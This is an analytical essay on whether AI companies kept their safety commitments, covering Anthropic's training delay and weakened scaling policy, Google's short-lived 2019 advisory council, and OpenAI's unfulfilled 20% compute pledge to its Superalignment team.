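In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is compatible with the six-week figure because six weeks is how late one training run starts at one company, while Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

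Whether two or three days is a disappointing result depends on the purpose of the delay. In September, the chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Measured against that goal, the delay resembles means-ends decoupling, since the company did what it announced but barely advanced the goal. But the stated purpose of this delay was to make time for security and alignment work, which could succeed even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Evidence of success would be better protection for the weights and the model when pretraining begins.

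In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that a reputation for safety is useful. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei, who has a stake in Anthropic's reputation as its chief executive, says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The practice gives Anthropic legitimacy, much as Meyer and Rowan described, but Amodei hopes rivals will copy the substance as well as the appearance.

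OpenAI and Anthropic announced these decisions themselves, so the decisions, like the famous failures, are not a random sample. If a company's policy called for a pause and its leaders ignored it, the public might never find out. Still, the pauses show that safety concerns can stop expensive work at a leading AI company, at least for a few weeks and under close public attention.

### Anthropic's loosened promise

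Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its written rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter level of protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer had to cover theft of model weights by some employees with access to the systems that process them.

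The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the promise not to train more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were ready in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone (Billy Perrigo, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Anthropic instead promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

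Critics can fairly say that the promise hardly restricted Anthropic while no model was close to triggering it, and that the company withdrew it as the restriction became real. Defenders can say that Anthropic made the plan sincerely, hoping rivals and governments would accept similar limits, and abandoned it when they did not. One could also say that competition forced the company to give it up. The change alone is not enough evidence to decide which explanation is right.

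Anthropic made the change openly, which is some evidence that the promise was not only for show. If the company had wanted only the credit, it could have left the promise in place and found a reason not to apply it. But weakening a policy also closes the gap between policy and practice. The company is then no longer decoupled in the sociologists' sense, even though the public has lost a safeguard. Anyone who checks only whether companies keep their current promises will miss this loss.

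In November, nine months after it withdrew the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway, so its conduct was stricter than February's policy changes would have suggested. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. The company can still end this restraint whenever it likes without breaking a rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, finds no consistent pattern in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times has no choice because of its circumstances.

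### What each explanation predicts

An investigator would expect to find different evidence under each of the four explanations. A case may match more than one row of the table. Evidence is most useful when it dates from before anyone had to defend the outcome.

| Explanation | Stated powers | Resources | Use in a dispute | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For show | Advisory or vague, with no right to delay or refuse anything | Little from the start, or a promise with no budget behind it | Members rarely object, and managers ignore them at no cost when they do | A name, a web page or nothing, with nobody assigned to the work |
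| Ordinary reorganisation | Responsibilities pass to other groups, preferably in writing | Staff and budget move with the work | Embedded staff still raise objections and sometimes get products changed | The same tasks, done by people an outsider could identify |
| Good-faith failure | Adequate on paper, but a poor fit for the problem that arises | Real spending, though perhaps too little or on the wrong things | The rules do not cover the case, or the warning comes too late | An investigation, repairs or a stronger replacement |
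| Defeat | Binding, such as a right to dismiss executives or stop a release | Enough to act, while opponents control staff, money or compute | Members use their power openly and are overruled or forced to back down | Reduced powers, or the same powers in the hands of new members |

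## Google's 2019 advisory council: what was promised and why it ended

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before it had met. Some critics called the council ethics washing, but that charge is hard to apply because Google never promised the council any power over its products.

### From announcement to closure

Google created the council partly because of the backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven in 2018. Google said it would not renew the contract, and that June it published its AI Principles. The principles listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four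 kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

In its launch announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google said the council would consider some of the hardest questions that arose under the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions. Google described their job as "providing diverse perspectives to inform our work" and gave them no power to delay or refuse a project. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said the council would "question our assumptions"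 and that the company wanted to see what agenda the members would set (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*).

Most of the protest concerned two of the eight members. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, which developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and her appointment revived the argument about Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that took a hard line on immigration and had argued against protections for gay and transgender people. The others were the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

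Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for his work on fairness and inclusion. He declined to say more. On 1 April, a group of employees published an open letter calling on Google to remove James. They cited her tweets, including her opposition to a bill that would prohibit discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, and wrote that Google's version of ethics "values proximity to power" over the wellbeing of transgender people and immigrants. By that evening, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). One employee who helped draft the letter argued that James's views mattered to the council's work because AI tends to fail for the same groups that the Heritage Foundation was already aiming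 to harm through its policies.

Some 2,500 employees eventually signed the petition. On 4 April Google announced that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board" because the council "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment". It promised to find different ways of getting outside opinions. Google did not explain in the statement why it had closed the whole council instead of replacing one member.

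James blamed what she called a "rage mob". In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she recalled being one of the black children who integrated a white school in Richmond in 1961, and compared the employees' hostility to what she had faced there. She also said the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views.

### Whether a council without power can be decoupled

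Decoupling requires a lasting gap between formal structure and practice, and the council existed for only nine days and did no work. Although Google never held the four meetings or published the report it had promised, it withdrew the promise publicly, so no one was left believing that eight outsiders were advising the company. The case against Google therefore depends mostly on what the council would have become.

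Many outside experts expected little of the council. For *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked 14 researchers, writers and campaigners what had gone wrong. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, said such a body must have the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products when AI was developing so quickly. She and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, also wanted companies to publish their criteria for choosing members. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, noted that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with a single lawyer.

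Evan Selinger, another philosopher, saw a more basic problem in the principles the council was supposed to interpret. People in universities, campaign groups and technology companies had told him that the principles were so flexible that Google would not have to give up any long-term growth, partly because the company had not clearly defined how it would enforce them. If they were right, even a council with a veto might have had little to enforce.

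Bryson, who had decided to stay on the council, disagreed with much of this. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she wrote that it was an advisory council, not an ethics board, and that nobody had meant it to have executive control of Google. The members were due to spend their entire first meeting, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, looking for faults in a face-recognition policy the company had drafted internally. Google had not published its selection criteria, but people there told Bryson that they had looked for members who knew things the company didn't, came from varied backgrounds, and would criticise it bluntly but also listen.

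Bryson's account is useful because she gave it within days of the council's closure and described a specific task. Google would not have needed to prepare a draft policy for the council to criticize if it had wanted only a list of respectable names. But Bryson had an interest in defending a body she had agreed to join, and she learned of Google's intentions from its staff. Nobody can know whether Google would have changed the policy after hearing the council's objections.

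Bryson and the critics disagree about whether the council should have examined a few policies or followed what Google was building. Four days a year might be enough to examine four policies properly, but it is plainly too little to follow Google's work. Kelsey Piper, who broke the news of the closure in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and said the board was badly designed for its goal. Piper took that goal to be accountability for every Google AI project, which is much more than Google had announced.

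An advisory body can operate as promised without influencing practice. Suppose the council had met four times and Google had published its report on schedule, but product managers had settled every question before the members discussed it. Google would have kept each of its stated commitments, but the advice would not have informed its work, a problem known as means-ends decoupling. An investigator could have looked for this by comparing drafts of the face-recognition policy from before and after the council discussed it, but the council closed before any such evidence could exist.

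The critics' main complaint was that Google had set up a body without power. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its work on Maven, told the Associated Press that companies that want oversight with no authority to restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all" (O'Brien and Lerman, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*). This can be a good criticism even if the council was not a case of decoupling. The council would probably have failed the test for a symbolic ethics office, which depends on whether the office has power. But that test was designed for a company that advertises more than its office can deliver, and Google's announcement was fairly modest; it was journalists who called the council an ethics board.

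### Employees, managers and the decision to close

The employees who organised the letter claimed the closure as their victory. "ATEAC is over, and we did this together," they wrote, in a message that Common Dreams (2019) reproduced. Several of the experts MIT Technology Review consulted also credited employee activism. On this reading, informal pressure from staff brought the council down, not neglect by managers.

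Google's managers had reasons to take the protest seriously. About 20,000 employees had walked out the previous November over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and it had already lost a military contract because of the Maven protest. VentureBeat suggested that fear of another such campaign might explain the decision.

But the letter's signatories wanted Google to remove James and to put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making". Google could have replaced her and accepted the anger of conservatives, or kept her and waited for the protest to fade. The employees had made the council difficult to keep, and managers decided that it was not worth the trouble. They closed it, which gave neither side what it had asked for.

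Shi, in *Google caves in to employee activism... this time*, doubted that staff pressure fully explained the council's closure, because employees had also protested against Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China, without getting the same result. Shi suggested that Google may simply have found it more convenient to disband a "rubber-stamp council" than to resist the attraction of the Chinese market. The council had never met, so calling it a rubber stamp was a prediction. Shi's point about convenience is better supported, because closing the council delayed no product and Google lost only the advice. A council with a real role might have been harder to give up.

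There is also some evidence that Google chose members partly to win political approval. MIT Technology Review speculated that Google included James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement. James wrote that the Heritage Foundation was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, and that the invitation had reassured her. After the closure she asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". She evidently connected her seat with conservatives' goodwill towards Google, but this doesn't establish that Google appointed her for that reason.

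Meyer and Rowan saw vagueness as a common way to keep incompatible audiences happy, but Google could not stay vague once it had published the names of the council's eight members. It offended employees by appointing James and conservatives by closing the council, so the council failed badly as a way of gaining legitimacy.

Incompetence explains a good deal of this. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, criticised Google for not telling members who they would be working with. Bryson recalled that an email "finally revealed" the other names, and admitted she had been too busy to look them up straight away. Most likely, some people at Google wanted the advice, the company also wanted the approval, and nobody had prepared for an argument about the membership. But Google could have kept the advice by starting again with different members, and its readiness to drop the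 council suggests that it did not value the advice very highly.

### The review process that stayed inside Google

ATEAC was an addition to a review system that Google already had. In December 2018, three months before announcing ATEAC, Google described three internal groups that decided how the AI Principles applied to new projects. A "responsible innovation team" made the first assessments, senior experts from across the company gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google said it planned to add a group of outside experts to "complement" this system.

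These internal groups could block products. They had completed more than 100 reviews by then, and Google said it had held back a small number of product uses. The best known was a general-purpose face-recognition API, an interface that would have let other companies build Google's face recognition into their own software. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the cloud division's reviewers proposed not offering it until the company had worked through important technical and policy questions, and the executive council agreed. Google later released a much narrower tool for recognising celebrities, which the executives also had to approve.

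The same update describes other decisions to refuse or limit work. In 2019 a cloud committee concluded that products for judging whether people should get credit could, with the technology and data of the time, disadvantage people by gender or race. It confirmed this in 2020. A separate committee then turned down many proposals for custom credit systems, and Google eventually paused that work across its cloud business. In 2021 the executive council let research on large language models continue "cautiously", but required a full review before Google launched any such model.

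Google employees held a veto over AI projects, since all four senior members of the committee that assessed custom AI deals had to agree. This answers part of the ethics-washing charge, because Google did sometimes apply its AI Principles in deciding what to sell. But it also lets critics make a more precise complaint, that Google gave the outside advisers no authority even though it had shown it knew how to give a review body some.

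Almost all the evidence about the internal review process comes from Google, which had good reason to publicise its refusals. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported that the company had reviewed hundreds of projects in a year. All three of the cases it explained in detail went ahead in some form: a research paper on synthetic speech, a marketplace for AI components, and a change to Google Translate to reduce gender bias. Reviewers did attach conditions, such as not releasing the code for the speech system. Senior product, research and business executives made the final decision on the most difficult cases, and they had to weigh commercial opportunities against ethical risks. An outside council could have told them when they got that balance wrong, even if it could not overrule them.

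### Outside advice after the council

As far as its public updates show, Google never set up another council with the same broad remit. *Responsible AI*, its first general update after the closure, was published in June 2019. It described talks with more than 4,000 "stakeholders" around the world but named no successor to the council. Such talks may be useful, but they don't give any particular person the job of examining a draft policy.

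Outsiders did examine at least one face-recognition product. Before Google released the celebrity tool, it hired the nonprofit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess the risks to human rights. Google reported in July 2020 that the assessment had influenced both the product's design and the rules for using it. This resembles the work Bryson expected to do, and may have had more effect, since BSR assessed a specific product before its launch. But Google decided when to seek outside advice. It wrote in a one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, that reviewers consult trusted external advisers "if necessary".

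In 2020, Google launched the closest thing to a replacement, the Equitable AI Research Roundtable. Academics and leaders of community-based nonprofits met with the company every quarter, about as often as the council would have met. They spoke for groups that are underrepresented in the technology industry and likely to be most affected by AI, so the roundtable came closer than the council to what the employees' letter requested. Whether Google had the letter in mind is not documented.

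The roundtable could only advise. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*, reported that it had given critical feedback on how to think about equity and vulnerability in AI. However, nine of the paper's twelve authors worked at Google Research, and feedback is easier to document than a changed decision. The roundtable's subject was also narrower than the council's, which included any difficult issue that came up under the AI Principles. Still, the roundtable lasted for years with no more authority than the council, and with members whom employees had less reason to oppose, which suggests that the council did not end because it lacked power.

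### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Google changed the rules that its internal reviews apply. It removed the section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", including the promise about weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025), and also dropped the promise about surveillance. In their place, Google said it would use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

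EPIC, a privacy campaign group, called the new language vague and the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Pichai had written in the *Financial Times* in January 2020 that "principles that remain on paper are meaningless", a line that Google later put on its slides. By 2025 Google had removed the weapons promise from its written principles. It avoided a possible gap between its rules and its conduct by relaxing the rules, as Anthropic did when it loosened its policy a year later. Reviewers could apply the new principles conscientiously and still approve projects that the old ones had excluded.

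The consequences became clearer in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report. It also states that the models must not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts under its AI Principles. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind that October, said the company seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. The 2018 principles might not have blocked the contract either, since they excluded technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and a general-purpose model has many other uses.

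Employees protested again, this time over a Pentagon contract, but they had less success than in 2018 or 2019 and could not stop it. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he fought the deal from inside the company before Google signed it. A Google director also left over the military contracts, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Google had lost almost nothing when employees ended the advisory council, and by the time of the Pentagon contract, the written promise that earlier protests had won was no longer in place.

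## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge: what was owed and what was delivered

OpenAI's best-known safety promise included a number, which makes it easier to check than Google's offer to listen to outside advice. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to research on controlling AI much more capable than humans. Ten months later, it closed the team it had set up to lead that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published any allocation figures, and the pledge is vague enough that the size of the shortfall depends on how one reads it.

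### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI made the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening summary, it announced a new team and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and were to lead the team.

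The team needed compute to carry out its plan. Companies then aligned models largely by having people rate the models' answers, and Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail once people could no longer judge the answers. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, test whether they could trust it, and then run it on a huge scale. Leike described this strategy as turning compute into alignment when he spoke to the podcaster Daniel Filan later that month, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Some of the early research also relied on compute. In "scalable oversight", for example, AI models help people evaluate work that is too difficult to judge alone, and a team with more chips can get better criticism from those models. Leike expected the staff to stay small, growing from about 20 people to perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably no more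 than 100 within four years.

Leike also told Filan that OpenAI wanted a share large enough to show that it was serious, and he thought 20% might exceed all other investments in alignment combined. He said a much larger share would have made people ask whether OpenAI could deliver it and still train state-of-the-art models. He did not know whether the team would need much less than 20% or a lot more, and the researchers still had to work out how to spend so much compute wisely.

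OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Leike said this meant all the compute the company could use at the time plus all it had placed purchase orders for. Chips ordered later did not count, so OpenAI never promised a fifth of the compute it would have in 2024 or 2026. Later accounts often omit this limit. Tech Brew, for instance, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had pledged "a fifth of its computing power".

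The schedule is vaguer, because OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 but did not say whether researchers would have a fifth of the 2023 stock for all four years or receive that amount in instalments. It also did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias. On a natural reading, compute for that existing work did not count toward the pledge.

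### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in *Fortune* on 21 May 2024, was the first detailed account of what the team received. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI allocated compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could request "flex" compute, meaning extra time on the company's chips. The sources said that the Superalignment team's regular budget never came close to the promised 20%, and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

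One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the total in the fourth. All the sources nevertheless agreed that the team never received anything near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Because the pledge was also a share of the compute secured by that date, this is more direct evidence of the shortfall than any figure based on OpenAI's later compute.

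The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, but readers therefore can't tell how close each person was to the budget or whether any had seen the allocations in writing. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

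The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than they are. Leike had told Filan about related work in which researchers supervised a large model only on problems a small model could solve, and tried to get it to do well on harder ones too. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

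Leike commented publicly when he resigned, a few days after Sutskever announced his own departure. On 17 May 2024 Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", but he gave no figure and did not mention the 20%. "Sometimes" is milder than the anonymous sources' accounts, though people leaving OpenAI then had a financial reason to choose their words carefully.

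OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took their reply to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on how to make later ones safe. In August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable future AI were still at the company (interview in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who had left included Collin Burns, who led the research on getting models to generalise from easy problems to hard ones. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

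Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's attempt to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said that the team had compute problems from the beginning. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different causes. If the trouble began in November, the team probably lost its compute because its leader had lost a power struggle. If the team was already short of compute in its first quarter, when Sutskever, a cofounder of the company, could still argue for it, it is more likely that nobody had ever budgeted for the pledge. Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits the November account a little better.

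### The reports of 1 to 2%

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. As Farrow and Marantz report it, OpenAI denies that this was the reason for the old chips but does not dispute the 1% to 2% figure.

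These four people may include some of Kahn's half-dozen, so there may be fewer than ten separate sources. The four also seem to have been recalling allocations from two or three years earlier. Still, both sets of reporters heard of a very large shortfall, and no one from OpenAI has publicly given a different figure.

The old chips may make the shortfall larger than the percentage suggests. A team with 2% of a company's chips has less than 2% of its computing power if those chips are slower than average, and how much less depends on the chip generations involved. For example, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts one Nvidia GB200 chip as about two and a half of the older H100s, though the GB200 went on sale only after OpenAI had closed the team. It is unclear from the extracts whether the 1 to 2% refers to chips, computing power or cost.

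### How large the shortfall was

The 20% and 1 to 2% figures are shares of different totals, so they are not directly comparable. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the former staff were describing a share of the larger amount it had later.

The share of OpenAI's current compute that the team should have held depends on how much the company's compute had grown since the pledge. If it had grown by a factor of 2.5, a number used here only for illustration, a team that had held a fifth of the July 2023 stock from the start would have 20% divided by 2.5, or 8%, of the current total. If OpenAI owed the team only 5% a year, the share would be 5% divided by 2.5, or 2%. The reported 1 to 2% is far below 8% but close to 2%.

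OpenAI has since published figures that allow a rough estimate of *k*. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put the company's compute, measured by electrical power, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These are year-end figures, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If compute tripled every year at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 2.6 times as much in May 2024 as in July 2023. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, which would make *k* about 3.3.

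Both estimates assume that compute grew at the same rate in the second half of 2023 as in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI has given no starting figure for that half-year. Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be between 0.15 and 0.25, so growth during 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

OpenAI counted chips it had ordered as "secured", which lowers *k* because the base of the pledge was larger than the stock of chips the company was running in July 2023. If every chip that arrived by May 2024 had already been on order when OpenAI made the pledge, *k* would be 1.

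| Growth factor *k*, July 2023 to May 2024 | Assumption | Share owed if the team held a fifth throughout | Share owed at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All new chips were already on order in July 2023 | 20% | 5% |
| 2.5 | Illustration only | 8% | 2% |
| 2.6 | Power capacity triples each year | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| 3.3 | Computing power quadruples each year | 6% | 1.5% |

If the team was due a full fifth from the start, OpenAI fell far short at any plausible rate of growth.2% of the company's compute would equal a fifth of the July 2023 stock only when its total compute was 10 times that stock (*k* = 10). At threefold growth a year, OpenAI would have reached that point in about August 2025, some 15 months after it closed the team.

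The case is closer if OpenAI owed 5% a year. It may then have roughly kept to the schedule, but only if the team's share of compute was near the top of the reported range and few chips were on order in July 2023. Leike's remark to Filan that access and orders together came to "actually really a lot" suggests otherwise. The answer also depends on when the team had 1 to 2%. Three months after the pledge, *k* would have been only about 1.3, and 5% a year would have meant nearly 4% of the company's compute.

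The pledged compute also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company grows. Threefold annual growth implies that OpenAI was running about 0.12 gigawatts in July 2023. A fifth of that is about 1.2% of its capacity at the end of 2025. Running the whole end-2025 fleet for 18 days would use as much energy as that fifth would use in four years. Even if purchase orders made the base five times as large, three months would be enough. So OpenAI could probably still deliver the literal amount before July 2027 without much difficulty. Delivery that late would be of little use to the researchers who asked for compute in 2023, and OpenAI had set itself the goal of solving the problem within the same four years.

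### Restating the pledge as company-wide safety

On 22 July 2024, five senators asked Altman in a US Senate letter (2024) whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators loosened the pledge's wording by leaving out "secured to date" and replacing the alignment of superintelligence with AI safety in general, although a footnote cited the original announcement.

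OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI was still upholding it, but did not say what percentage it had allocated so far. On 1 August, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduces the post).

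OpenAI had a point about the recipients, because the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute to aligning superintelligence. But counting all safety work substantially redefines the pledge, whatever OpenAI privately intended in 2023. It lets the company include tests of its current products and efforts to stop people misusing ChatGPT, which it had described in 2023 as separate from the new team's work. Much of that was already under way, so OpenAI could have met part of the pledge without giving any team more compute.

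Altman's post also omitted that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. Read literally, the post would commit OpenAI to a fifth of all the compute it now runs, which is many times a fifth of what it had then. OpenAI kept the limit in its answer to the senators, so the omission was probably loose phrasing.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure that is easy to confuse with the pledge. That 20% is extra compute on top of what the monitored models use, not a fifth of the company's compute. OpenAI could reasonably count it towards the pledge as restated in 2024, but this would be hard to justify under the 2023 wording, because the monitoring is meant to contain models that OpenAI already has.

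OpenAI's alignment research may have more compute now. An alignment team member who posts as roon called it in 2026 "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. Roon said its work, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models, was at least as concerned with the gravest risks as the Superalignment team's had been. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment research but thinks most of it improves existing or near-future models and is not a viable route to aligning superintelligence. Even if roon is right, more compute in 2026 does not show how much the earlier team received.

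### Why the compute did not arrive

OpenAI broke the pledge as most readers would have understood it in July 2023. It announced a new team and a fifth of its compute in the same sentence, and readers would not have expected the team to get only 1 or 2%. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the literal wording, because the four years are not over and the company could still claim to be on schedule. The evidence that managers tolerated the gap is much stronger than in Google's case. If Kahn's sources are right, the team repeatedly asked for more compute, and executives who could have provided it knew of the shortage and refused.

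The most generous explanation is that OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute late and closed the team before doing so, though nobody has produced a schedule. Such a plan would have made sense, because the researchers could not run an automated alignment researcher at huge scale before building one, and Leike said in 2023 that they were still working out how to spend their share. But the team was apparently never told of a schedule, and OpenAI did not mention one to the senators, although it would have been an obvious answer to their question.

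The target may have been unrealistic. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The remark is second-hand. It could be an admission that OpenAI announced a number it did not expect to meet, or a judgement Murati reached later, when demand for chips exceeded what anyone had planned for. Either way, it counts against the lenient readings of the pledge, in which OpenAI promised only 5% a year, or very little until 2026. Those promises would have been easy to keep, so Murati would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic unless she thought it was much larger.

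A company can make an unrealistic promise in good faith and admit the mistake when it discovers it, as Anthropic did when it loosened its scaling policy in 2026. OpenAI instead told the senators that it was upholding its commitment, a few months after an executive had reportedly called the commitment unachievable and the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI's leaders may have been acting in good faith in 2023, but this makes it harder to believe that they still were by 2024.

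Leike suggested another motive, telling *The New Yorker* that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool." This fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which legitimacy helps an organisation secure willing employees. Many OpenAI researchers worried about losing control of advanced AI, and a large commitment gave them a reason to stay. Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he said this. He was also describing the pledge's effect, which is not necessarily why OpenAI made it, and the company could have wanted both to keep its researchers and to support their research.

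Sutskever and Leike almost certainly meant what they wrote, because they stood to receive the compute and their own work depended on it. Much less is known about what Altman and the executives who controlled the budget intended. Altman had argued for an in-house team that spring, after earlier talk of endowing a prize, but that does not establish how much compute he expected to give it. The first quarterly budget after the announcement would be better evidence than anything either side has said since. If it contained no large allocation for superintelligence alignment and no plan to increase the allocation, then OpenAI had publicly promised compute without arranging to provide it.

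## OpenAI's board in November 2023: whether its formal power was real

On paper, the executives who set the Superalignment team's compute answered to a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman, and four days later it decided to take him back. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the dismissal last.

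### A board with a duty to its mission

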